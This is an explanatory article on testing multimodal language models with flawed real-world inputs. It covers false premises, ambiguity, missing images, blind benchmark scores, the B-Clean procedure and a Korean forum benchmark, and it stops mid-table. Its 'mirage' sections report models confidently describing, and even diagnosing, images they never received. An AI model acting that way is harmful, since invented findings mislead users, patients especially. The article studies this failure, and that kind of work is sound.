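# Testing multimodal language models on flawed and incomplete real-world inputs

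## What do curated benchmarks assume, and how do real inputs differ?

A multimodal language model (or multimodal model; MLLM, LMM or VLM in research papers) takes images or video as well as text and replies in text. Developers compare these models mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In most benchmark questions, the picture shows the thing asked about and one answer is right. But users also ask about objects that are not in the photo, photograph the wrong side of a packet, or give an instruction that could refer to either of two things. Since 2016, researchers have built tests from such flawed inputs, in which nobody could properly answer the request as given from the image. The tests check whether a model points out the problem or answers as if nothing were wrong.

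### How a multimodal model turns a picture into an answer

Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the standard design of the time. An image encoder compresses the picture into numerical features, patch by patch. A projector maps those features into the numerical space that the language model uses for words. The language model, which its makers have already trained on text, then receives the image features and the words of the request as one sequence and writes its reply token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. With $H_v$ for the image features and $H_q$ for the request, the probability of a reply $y_1, \ldots, y_L$ is

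$$p(y_1,\ldots,y_L \mid H_v, H_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid H_v, H_q, y_{<i}).$$

This formula has no term for whether the image and the request belong together. The image features influence the next word alongside what the language model learned from text, and the model can produce a probable next word just as well when the features come from a black frame or when there are no features at all.

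Whether a model objects therefore depends on its training. Developers first train it on pairs of images and captions, usually adjusting only the projector, and then on example dialogues, adjusting the language model too. The captions normally fit their images, and the example questions normally have answers. In *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, Davis (2021) explained that earlier systems trained only on answerable questions would always give an answer, because every training example rewarded answering. Developers can add examples in which the right reply is an objection, but they have to do so on purpose.

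### What curation removes

*MMBench* (2023), a widely used test of general visual ability, defines a benchmark item as a question, a set of choices, an image and an answer. One item in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems, shows a logo shaped like a multiplication sign on a grid of one-inch squares and asks for the logo's area in square inches, with 10 as the stored answer.

Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) built *MMMU* from 13,000 questions that more than 50 university students gathered from textbooks and online material or wrote themselves. The team then removed duplicates, corrected typos and formatting, and threw out the roughly 10% that were very easy. That left about 11,500 questions, 94% of them multiple choice. The written rules for the students required every question to contain at least one image, to be unambiguous, and to have an answer that was either one of the options or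 a few words long. Unclear cases went to a team meeting.

Other teams filter with models as well as people. *MMBench* excluded items that could be answered from the text alone and items with a faulty question, choices or answer. *BMMR* (2025), a larger collection of academic questions, had a weak model answer each item 32 times. It kept an open-ended item if between 20% and 60% of the replies matched the reference answer, and passed items below that range to a stronger model, then to a third. A question has a false premise if it assumes something that the image shows to be untrue. A filter like BMMR's would tend to discard such questions because they have no correct reference answer for the replies to match.

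Curation rules make it practical to grade thousands of replies automatically, but they also discard, as defects in the data, the inputs that cause trouble in use. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the usual evaluation assumes that the object is present, the facts agree, the task is feasible and the reference is clear. A more basic assumption is that the image arrived and is legible. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that someone has already judged pictures taken from the web "worthy to upload to the internet". Even in a curated benchmark, a question may not require its image. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) reports that models could answer some MMMU questions from the text alone.

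### Kinds of flaw

In an everyday example from Yan and colleagues, a user tells an assistant to turn off the computer and store it away, but the picture shows more than one laptop. Small changes to the desk or the instruction produce the other cases.

| Case | What the photo shows | What the user says | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound input | One laptop | "Put the computer away." | Do it |
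| Ambiguity | Two laptops | "Put the computer away." | Ask which one |
| False premise | Two laptops, no printer | "What colour is the printer?" | Explain that there is no printer |
| Missing information | Two closed laptops | "How much memory does the left one have?" | Decline: the photo cannot show it |
| Contradiction | A laptop with one brand on its lid and another on its label | "What brand is it?" | Report that the two disagree |
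| Impossible request | A laptop beside a much smaller drawer | "Put it in the drawer." | Explain that it will not fit |
| Clutter | A laptop among papers, phones and cables | "Is the laptop open?" | Answer, ignoring the rest |
| Poor or absent image | A dark blur, or nothing | "Is the laptop open?" | Report the problem and request a new photo |

Unlike the other flaws, clutter makes a question harder to answer but not unanswerable. If a model refuses to answer a question about a crowded desk, the refusal is usually a mistake.

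Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues (2017), in *The Promise of Premise*, define a premise as a fact about the image that the wording of a question implies. "What brand of racket is the man holding?" implies that there is a man, that there is a racket and that the man is holding the racket, which they write as (man), (racket) and (man, holding, racket). If at least one premise is false, the question does not apply to the image. They leave out questions about existence and number because a question like "How many giraffes are in the image?" does not presuppose giraffes, since the answer can be zero.

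Information can be missing in more ways than the table suggests. Davis distinguishes several of them using a photo of a picnic. A man's eyes are too small for the viewer to make out their colour. Other things are hidden behind an object or outside the frame, and some distances can't be judged from a flat picture. No photo could show what the people are talking about. Davis concedes that many of these cases depend on the viewer, since someone who knows trees might name the species from the strip of trunk at the edge of the frame. So if ordinary annotators decide which questions in a test are unanswerable, a model with sharper perception or wider knowledge may be marked wrong for a correct answer.

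People also confuse missing information with ambiguity. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), a study of ambiguous questions about images, counts a question as ambiguous when annotators are in effect answering different questions. If they agree on what the user wants to know but the image doesn't show it, the information is missing, and another photo might supply it. An underspecified question, one that doesn't give a reader enough to tell what the user is asking, needs clarification from the user. If a user asks about "the computer" and there are several on the desk, a second photo of the desk won't reveal which one they meant.

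### Four acceptable responses

A model can reasonably do one of four things: answer, correct the premise, ask, or abstain.

A model should answer a sound request, and also a damaged one whose meaning is still clear. Gurari and colleagues collected recorded questions from blind users, and the recordings often start late or run on. As a result, one question reads "oven set to thanks?" Gurari and colleagues judge, reasonably, that anyone can tell what this user wanted. Asking for clarification would only waste the user's time.

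A reply should correct a user's false belief. When a user asks about the colour of someone's boots, Davis prefers "Those aren't boots, they're black sandals" to a bare denial because it clears up the likely confusion. Contradictions and impossible requests also call for correction, since the user has assumed that the facts agree or that the plan would work. Yan and colleagues describe a user who wants to clean a marble statue with the vinegar and steel wool beside it. A good reply warns that both would damage the marble and suggests a safer method.

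Asking for missing information makes sense when the user can supply it and the answer depends on it. Asking requires an extra turn from the user, which is a minor inconvenience if a robot is about to switch off somebody's computer and a larger one in casual conversation.

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the evidence is insufficient. It is appropriate when the image does not determine the answer and clarification from the user would not help. A useful abstention includes the reason, because the user's next step depends on it. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, note that a user should retake a photo that is poor or does not show the answer, but reword a question that is ambiguous or invalid.

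The opposite error is false abstention, declining a question that the model could have answered. A model that refused every question would never wrongly describe a missing printer, but nobody would use it. *Question Relevance in VQA* (Ray, Christie and colleagues, 2016) provides some early evidence on how people weigh the two errors. Crowd workers compared two systems' replies to 120 questions. One system always answered, while the other first judged whether the question suited the image. The workers picked the second as more intelligent and reasonable in 65.8% of comparisons and the first in 1.6%. They often preferred a mistaken refusal to a wrong answer. But four-fifths of the questions did not fit their image, which favoured the cautious system, and the workers did not need the answers themselves.

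### Where the field came from

Ray and colleagues also built the first dataset of false-premise questions about images. They had noticed that every system of the day produced an answer whatever the input. One replied "fire hydrant" when asked "What is the capital of Argentina?" about an unrelated photo. Their dataset paired images with random questions, and human judges found that the question did not fit the image in 79% of the 10,793 pairs. However, random pairs are easy to reject because they tend to mismatch completely. A year later, Mahendru and colleagues made the task harder by assembling 53,911 cases in which the question almost fit the image. For example, they took a question about the colour of a fork, originally asked about a picture of a meal with an orange fork beside it, and paired it with a similar picture of food and chopsticks.

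Researchers manufactured the flaws in both projects, whereas those in the VizWiz dataset, which Gurari and colleagues published in 2018, came from users. VizWiz was a phone application, released in 2011, that let blind people take a photo, record a spoken question and receive an answer from a person. In all 14 earlier datasets that the team compared, the images came from existing collections or computer graphics, and the questions came from paid workers, research staff or templates. VizWiz users wanted to know things such as what was in a tin or whether milk had expired, and they could not see whether their photo showed what they were asking about.

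The published set has 31,173 questions, each with ten answers from crowd workers. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the answers were "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image". The original submissions to the application were probably worse, because before publication the team removed 7,477 entries whose questions had fewer than two words, as well as several hundred blurred or overexposed images that might have hidden private details. Sighted users would send fewer ruined photos, so the figure does not apply to users in general. In 2021, Davis wrote that he had found no dataset of questions that sighted people asked in a comparably natural setting.

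Even so, the number shows how far a benchmark score can mislead. Let $f$ be the share of inputs that are flawed, $a$ the share of sound inputs that a model answers correctly, and $d$ the share of flawed inputs that get a suitable response. The user experiences

$$r = (1-f)\,a + f\,d,$$

while a curated benchmark measures only $a$. Take a hypothetical model with $a = 0.9$ and $d = 0.1$. At the VizWiz rate of flawed inputs, it responds properly about 67% of the time.

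In 2018, systems trained on VQA 2.0, a standard curated dataset, had a very low $d$. They were right on about 7% of the unanswerable VizWiz questions, compared with roughly 80% for systems trained on VizWiz itself. The comparison is a little unfair because the VQA 2.0 systems could choose only among the 3,000 most common answers in their training data, but it does support Davis's point about training.

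Bhattacharya and colleagues compared VizWiz and VQA 2.0 by asking crowd workers why people had given different answers to the same question. Workers blamed a poor image in 23.8% of the VizWiz cases and 2.6% of the VQA 2.0 cases. They attributed 81.3% of the disagreements overall to ambiguity, which is probably too high, because *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* found that many of the examples labelled ambiguous in fact lacked visual evidence.

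Once general-purpose multimodal models arrived, researchers adapted curated benchmarks to test how models handle unanswerable questions. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) took MMBench and deleted the correct option from some questions, attached unrelated options to others, and swapped the image in the rest. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading multimodal model, scored 80.0% on the original questions with a prompt chosen for accuracy. The researchers then paired each original question with a version missing the correct option, and counted a pair only if the model handled both. GPT-4V scored 49.0% on these pairs with a plain prompt. On the same two measures, LLaVA-1.5, an open model, fell from 74.4% to 0.6%. Both models are now several generations old, but the test is still in use. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of how to make models abstain by adjusting their internal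 features, reports results on it.

In 2025, Yan and colleagues shifted the emphasis to requests that look valid. They argue that success on these requests depends on detecting that something is "silently wrong", and their test suite, RUMS, consists of such cases. For example, a user might ask a model to put the computer away without noticing that there are two. The request does not hint at the second computer, so the model has to raise the problem unprompted, which is called spontaneous detection. Guided detection is easier because the prompt includes an instruction to check for a flaw, but a user who has not noticed the second computer has no reason to include one.

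## How well can models score without seeing the image?

When an upload fails, a multimodal model may receive only the question, and it should reply that there is no image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, Stanford, March 2026) found that leading models usually described one anyway. The models also kept most of their accuracy on well-known benchmarks when the images were removed, which raises the question of what those benchmarks measure.

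### Questions about images that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image it never received. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input.

Phantom-0 measures how often models answer as if they could see an image that was never provided. It has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from X-rays to satellite views. Each question refers to a missing image, as in "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models received no other instructions. GPT-5 checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

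The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average. For most of them, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt included a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

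The judge checked only for an admission, so a short answer with no visual detail also counted as a mirage. That seems fair, since the user would be misled either way. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) reused the grading instructions with a different judge model and found that its verdicts on replies to blank images agreed well with human annotators'.

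Asadi and colleagues sent their questions through developer APIs. In the companies' own chat applications, models flagged the missing image more often, but mirages returned at similar rates when the line "Number of attachments: 1" was added. Software that indicates an attachment but fails to include it would create the same situation.

The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image: a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They ran each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The invented findings leaned towards serious illness, with frequent diagnoses including melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so these runs do not show how often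 the model would diagnose a disease if an upload simply failed.

### The mirage score and what it leaves out

For the benchmark tests, Asadi and colleagues used four models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the six benchmarks were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical (VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for expert-level medical questions). Each model answered the questions with the images and then blind, meaning without them. The prompt stayed the same, so it still referred to an image, and for the multiple-choice sets it demanded exactly one answer. The mirage score compares the two accuracies:

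$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{A_{\text{blind}}}{A_{\text{image}}} \times 100\%.$$

Without seeing the images, each model averaged between 70% and 80% across the six benchmarks. The average score across models ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, with the medical benchmarks towards the top. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* concluded that the image contributed "only the remaining 20 to 30 percent" of performance.

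The score does not support that conclusion, partly because it gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is then $A = k + (1-k)c$, which gives $k = (A-c)/(1-c)$. Comparing what the model knows in the two conditions gives a corrected score:

$$\frac{k_{\text{blind}}}{k_{\text{image}}} = \frac{A_{\text{blind}} - c}{A_{\text{image}} - c}.$$

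A model that answers 60% of four-option questions correctly without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 75%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both accuracies lowers the score to $35/55$, or 64%. Guessing distorts the score more on yes/no questions. A model that guesses blindly at 50% and reaches 80% with images has a mirage score of 62.5%, although it got nothing from the text. All 430 VQA-RAD questions in the study were yes/no questions.

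Asadi and colleagues report blind counts for three models on three of the benchmarks, which is enough to apply the correction. The last column below follows their description of the benchmarks and assumes four answer options for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two.

| Benchmark | Model | Blind | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
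| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
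| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Even after correction, the blind scores are high for tests of vision. But the figures contradict one of the study's main claims, that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from images for every pairing of model and benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of MicroVQA questions correctly without the images and gained 37 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38% without the images and gained 40 points with them.

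The Decoder's reading has another problem, which correcting for chance can't fix. A model that could answer a question from the text alone may still use the image when it has one. If it gets 60 questions right without images and 80 right with them, at least 20 of its correct answers depended on the image, but it may have used the image for all 80.

### What the text gives away

Even a well-designed question can contain text that helps a model answer without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on cases from two medical journals, each with a short patient history and one or more images. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. A doctor who knows a patient's age, symptoms and history can often name the likely disease before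 seeing a scan, and a model that does the same is reasoning well. Such questions may therefore be a poor test of vision even if they test medical knowledge well.

Gu and colleagues then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. The text of these questions, such as "What is the diagnosis?", held no clues. With five options, guessing would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, its score without the images dropped to 20%, so its advantage over guessing had depended on the original options. It may have memorised the published cases or learned patterns in how examiners choose wrong answers.

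GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the same 175 questions without the images because it usually refused to answer. A blind score therefore depends on how often the model guesses as well as on the information in the text, and a low score can be a sign of good behaviour.

Asadi and colleagues showed that a model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can score highly without seeing the images. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, and ReXVQA, a large collection of four-option questions about chest X-rays. They trained the model on 100,000 of the questions and answers without the X-rays. On test questions it had not been trained on, the model outscored every leading multimodal model and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that read as though it had examined the X-ray. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA,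 so its original training is unlikely to have included the test questions.

The comparison with radiologists is less alarming than it sounds because the small model had trained on 100,000 answered questions from the same source. The radiologists had not, and as far as anyone knows, neither had the leading models. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA questions follow patterns that reveal many of the answers, but it provides no evidence that the small model could help a patient whose doctor asks a question in some other way.

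Benchmark makers have tried to remove such questions. MMMU-Pro's makers filtered out those that text-only models could solve, and MicroVQA's makers asked models to guess without the image. Asadi and colleagues argue that asking for a guess misses part of the problem. They tested GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks, and its accuracy fell on all three when an added instruction said the image had been removed and told it to guess and explain its choice. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower with the instruction in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

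They suggest that a model in "mirage mode" draws on patterns that it does not use when the prompt makes clear that it is guessing. That is possible, but they tested one model and one wording, and the instruction changed more than the model's information about the image. Asking a model to guess may also make it reason less carefully. Under either explanation, a benchmark filter that asks models to guess will let through questions that the same models can answer without the image.

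### Why training permits it

In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues traced the behaviour to how developers train multimodal models. Each training example consists of an image $V$, a question $Q$ and a correct answer $A$. The model assigns the correct answer a probability, $p(A \mid Q, V)$, and its penalty, called the loss, is $-\log p(A \mid Q, V)$. The lower this probability, the higher the loss.

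Even the best possible model has some loss if the question and image leave the answer uncertain. Its average loss equals that remaining uncertainty, the conditional entropy $H(A \mid Q, V)$. The best model that ignores the image has an average loss of $H(A \mid Q)$, the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The difference between them is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

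The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. The extra loss from ignoring the image equals this quantity.

Imagine a training set in which every X-ray comes with the question "Is there a fracture?" The answer is yes for 90% of them, and the X-ray always settles the matter. A model that reads X-rays perfectly has a loss of zero. A model that ignores them and always gives "yes" a probability of 90% has an average loss of

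$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

If yes and no were equally common, ignoring the X-ray would add a full bit to a model's average loss per answer. If 99% of the answers were yes, it would add only 0.08 bits. The more predictable the answers are from the questions, the less a model's training loss falls when it learns to use the image.

As long as the image adds any information, though, a model must use it to reach the lowest loss. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that a model that ignores images can come close to the lowest loss, not that training produces such a model. They suspect that training tends to do so because the language model is already well trained on text and can reduce the loss quickly without the image.

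This explains how a model could do well on a benchmark without looking, but a mirage also requires it to answer when there is nothing to look at. Since training questions normally fit their images, the loss puts no constraint on what the model does with a blank image, a wrong one or none. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then behaves as if it averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question. With $\varnothing$ for the missing image and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ for how likely each image $v$ is, given the question $q$, a simple version is

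$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \sum_v p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q).$$

Suppose 70% of the mole photos in a model's training data show melanoma and the rest show harmless moles. The model answers "melanoma" for 95% of the melanomas and 5% of the harmless moles. Without a photo, it would answer "melanoma" with a probability of $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$. People tend to publish medical images because they show something noteworthy, which would explain Gemini 3 Pro's grim diagnoses.

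The averaging is an assumption that nobody has observed inside a model. However, one of the group's experiments fits the wider claim that ordinary training leaves these inputs unsupervised. When the group further trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only on questions with valid images, its rate of unsupported answers to blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%. The group's own training method adds blank and wrong images, with a refusal as the correct answer.

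### Cleaning a benchmark with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose to repair existing benchmarks with a procedure called B-Clean:

1. Run every model under comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and list the questions that each one answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that appears on at least one list.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and on the benchmark's training set, if there is one, and remove any further questions that it answers correctly.
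4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

They applied it to three benchmarks, using GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models and skipping the optional step. It removed about three-quarters of the questions in each, leaving 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. Scores were mostly lower on the remaining questions. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 dropped from 61.5% to 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro from 68.8% to 23.2%. The drops on MMMU-Pro were smaller, from 76.0% to 67.1% for GPT-5.1 and from 81.0% to 72.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

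Many of the removed questions were probably sound, because one lucky guess by any model was enough to remove a question. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions. With four options, it would be 58%. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It flagged 61% of their multiple-choice questions, while independent guessing would have flagged 70%. The rate was lower than for guessing partly because the models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. Lucky guesses are rare on open-ended questions that aren't yes/no, and the rule flagged 17.5% of those. That is a better indication of how many questions can be answered from the text alone, although the open-ended questions came mostly from sets about documents and text in photos, where the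 image matters most.

The way B-Clean selects questions also lowers scores. A model that ignored the image and always gave the same answer to a question would score zero on the cleaned set, because B-Clean removes every question it gets right. The remaining questions include those whose text points to a wrong answer and any whose stored answer is wrong. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below 20%, the score expected from guessing, on the cleaned MicroVQA. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and recommend using them only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

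The order of the models changed on two benchmarks after cleaning, but the new order is tentative because it depends on about five questions in MMMU-Pro and ten in MedXpertQA-MM. The more solid finding is that Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed GPT-5.1 by eight points on the full MMMU-Pro but was level with it after cleaning.

A cleaned benchmark may still contain shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) showed with text datasets that some shortcuts are visible only in the full input, so a test on part of the input misses them. In a set of X-rays, the answer to every question about pneumonia might be yes whenever the image carries the mark of a certain ward's scanner. A test without the images would not reveal this shortcut, because the model would never see the mark.

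### What blind scores show about a model that has the image

A high blind score, once corrected for chance, shows that a model can answer many of a benchmark's questions without the image, so a good overall result on that benchmark is weak evidence of visual ability. The AI critic Marcus went further in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, calling the Stanford work a damning paper on "the illusion of visual understanding". Asadi and colleagues, who did the Stanford work, state that they do not claim that models never use images.

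Test results give good evidence that models do use the images. The cleaned version of MMMU-Pro contains only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the image. With the image, it got 67.1% of them right, far above the 25% expected from guessing. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, average accuracy on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, was 12% without the image and 89% with it. Images added only one percentage point on MedXpertQA-MM in those tests, but most of the models had to answer within 128 tokens, which cut off longer replies. In the Stanford tests, where models could reason at length, images added between 17 and 40 points on the same benchmark. How much images help on a benchmark therefore depends partly on which models are tested and how.

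Researchers met the same problem earlier in text-only tasks. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether one follows from the other. Models could often find the right label from the second sentence alone. The researchers took such examples and edited the rest of the input so that the correct label changed. A model relying on the second sentence alone would have kept its old answer. A model trained on the full input gave the new correct answer in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and in 42% for the other. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score on partial input shows only that a model might be ignoring the rest.

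Running the same model with and without the image does not establish whether it relies on the image either. If its answer stays the same, it may have ignored the image, or the image and the text may have supported the same answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that if the answer changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar input, because a model trained only on complete inputs may behave oddly on incomplete ones.

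This weakens a recent attempt to find mirages inside models that do have the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) labels a reply mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image, and sound if the model instead says it needs to see the image. Because the labels depend on this comparison, a correct answer supported by both text and image can count as a mirage. On matched pairs, where guessing would give 50%, a standard linear classifier using the model's internal activity predicted the label correctly 72% of the time for one open model and 61% for another. The paper hypothesizes that some mirages come from text patterns and others from an invented image inside the model.

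Changing the image is a more direct test. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that matched a different option, leaving the text alone. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they take as a sign of brittle shortcuts. A model that ignored the images would have kept its original answers, nearly all of which were now wrong, but GPT-5 chose the new correct answer about half the time, so the image often determined its reply. In the other cases it may have relied on the text or a memorised answer, though Gu and colleagues concede that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

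## How do models do on the questions and photos people actually send?

People who attach a photo often write very little, because they expect readers to look at it. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such questions from Korean internet forums. The best models of 2025 scored just under 50%. When the researchers rewrote the questions to spell out the context, scores rose by 8 to 22 points. They concluded that much of the difficulty comes from what users leave out and not from the limits of the models. That conclusion is too strong, because the rewritten questions also supplied some information that the models would otherwise have had to get from the photos.

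### From 86,052 forum posts to 653 questions

The test set, HAERAE-Vision, started as 86,052 questions with images from nine Korean platforms, ranging from a general question site to gaming, science and coding forums. Each question came with a community answer, and the team favoured answers that the asker had accepted or that had drawn a lot of attention. They then cut the collection down in four main steps:

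1. GPT-4o flagged questions that were unsafe, subjective or tied to a particular date. This left 43,381.
2. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 answered the questions, and the team dropped those where the replies matched the community answer well on average. This left 5,360.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question with and without its image, and the team dropped those where the image made little difference. This left 1,040.
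4. Seven Korean annotators removed unclear or faulty items and reworded some ambiguous ones. This left 653.

In one surviving question, a user asks for the name of a worm-like creature in a photo from the sea off Jeju Island. In another, a user asks how to remove "this", meaning a metal fitting that stayed on the ceiling when its hook came off. Few of the surviving questions are underspecified in the strict sense, since the photo usually makes clear what the user wants. The correct response is always an answer, and a model that only asked for clarification would get no credit.

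A model turned each community answer into a checklist of one to five points for grading. In the sea-creature case, a reply must name the species, *Dendropoma maxima*, and make clear that it is a snail, not a worm. GPT-5 Mini then graded each point 1 if the reply met it, 0.5 if it partly met it and 0 otherwise. A question's score is the average of its grades, and a model's overall score is the average over all the questions, so every question counts equally regardless of how many points it has.

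A reply that says "snail" without the species earns 50% on that question, so a score of 48% does not mean that 48% of the replies were right.

Choi and colleagues graded 45 models on the original questions and six of them on the rewritten ones. They also gave two models web search.

| Model | Original | Original, with search | Rewritten | Rewritten, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 55.6% | 57.6% | 59.7% |
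| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | – | 56.7% | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 51.1% | 53.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | – | 43.0% | – |

The low scores are partly a result of how the questions were filtered. The second filtering step removed 87.6% of the remaining questions because strong models of 2024 could answer them. If GPT-5 would have scored 80% on those, its average over both groups would be about 76%, not 48%. The filter also favours questions whose community answer is unusual, since even good replies would not match it. In one case, a programmer asks why a red line appears under a variable, and the checklist requires the explanation that the project's folder path contains Korean characters. A model that offered another plausible cause would fail.

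A small English trial fits this reading. The team put questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, through the same steps, but the difficulty filter removed only about 5%. On 100 of the remaining questions, GPT-5 scored 60.8% and GPT-5 Nano 44.4%. Culture probably accounts for some of the difference too, because 23.7% of the Korean questions require knowledge of Korean life. For example, one photo showed orange bags beside a country road. They were sandbags for winter snow, but models identified them as safety markers or wasp traps.

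### What the rewrites gave away

GPT-5.1 wrote the clearer versions, and three annotators checked them against the images. Besides clarifying the wording, the model was told to include essential details from the image, name people, places and objects, and make the question answerable without the image. It could also look up names implied by the question or by the community's answer.

In one original question, a player asks whether there are more baby dragons "besides those 3". The rewrite states that the game is *Genshin Impact* and names the character who sets the task. A model given the original has to recognise the game from a screenshot, which a test of vision should measure. Forum members must have recognised it to answer the question. The gain of 8 to 22 points therefore reflects both clearer wording and having someone else identify the picture. A third version that clarified the wording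 but added nothing from the image would separate the two effects.

Choi and colleagues support their interpretation with an error analysis in which a model labelled each failure. The share of errors labelled "lack of explicitness" fell from 84.3% to 69.7% after rewriting. But the label means the reply left out facts on the checklist, which can happen for many reasons besides a vague question.

They also report that smaller models benefit most. That claim depends heavily on GPT-5 Nano's gain in Korean. GPT-5 Mini gained less than GPT-5, and Nano's gain of 3.2 points in the English trial was the smallest of the four models tested. Perhaps Nano is poor at recognising Korean text and products in images, and the rewrites meant it didn't have to.

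The comparison with search has a similar problem. Giving the models search on the original questions recovered 7.6 of the 9.6 points that GPT-5 gained from rewriting, and 5.9 of the 7.8 that GPT-5 Mini gained. Choi and colleagues instead stress that GPT-5 did worse on the original questions with search than on the rewritten ones without it, and infer that search cannot make up for what users omit. But the rewritten questions had already benefited from search, because GPT-5.1 used it to confirm names and the annotators used it to correct mistakes. Choi and colleagues' explanation for the remaining gap is still plausible: "How do I do this?" contains no words worth searching for, so the model must first work out what the picture shows.

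Either way, users who know the name of the game or the part should type it. But people often send a photo because they don't know it.

### Photos by blind users

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) studied photos taken by people who, unlike most forum users, cannot see whether their photo shows the thing they are asking about. They used 1,859 photos of household products from the VizWiz collection. Of these, 729 had no quality problem. For each of the other 1,130, at least four of five crowd workers had reported a fault such as blur, bad framing or rotation. The researchers kept a photo only if they could identify the product themselves, sometimes with an online search.

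Four models captioned every photo, and people graded the captions by hand. A caption had to give the right product, brand and variety.

| Photo | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality problem | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
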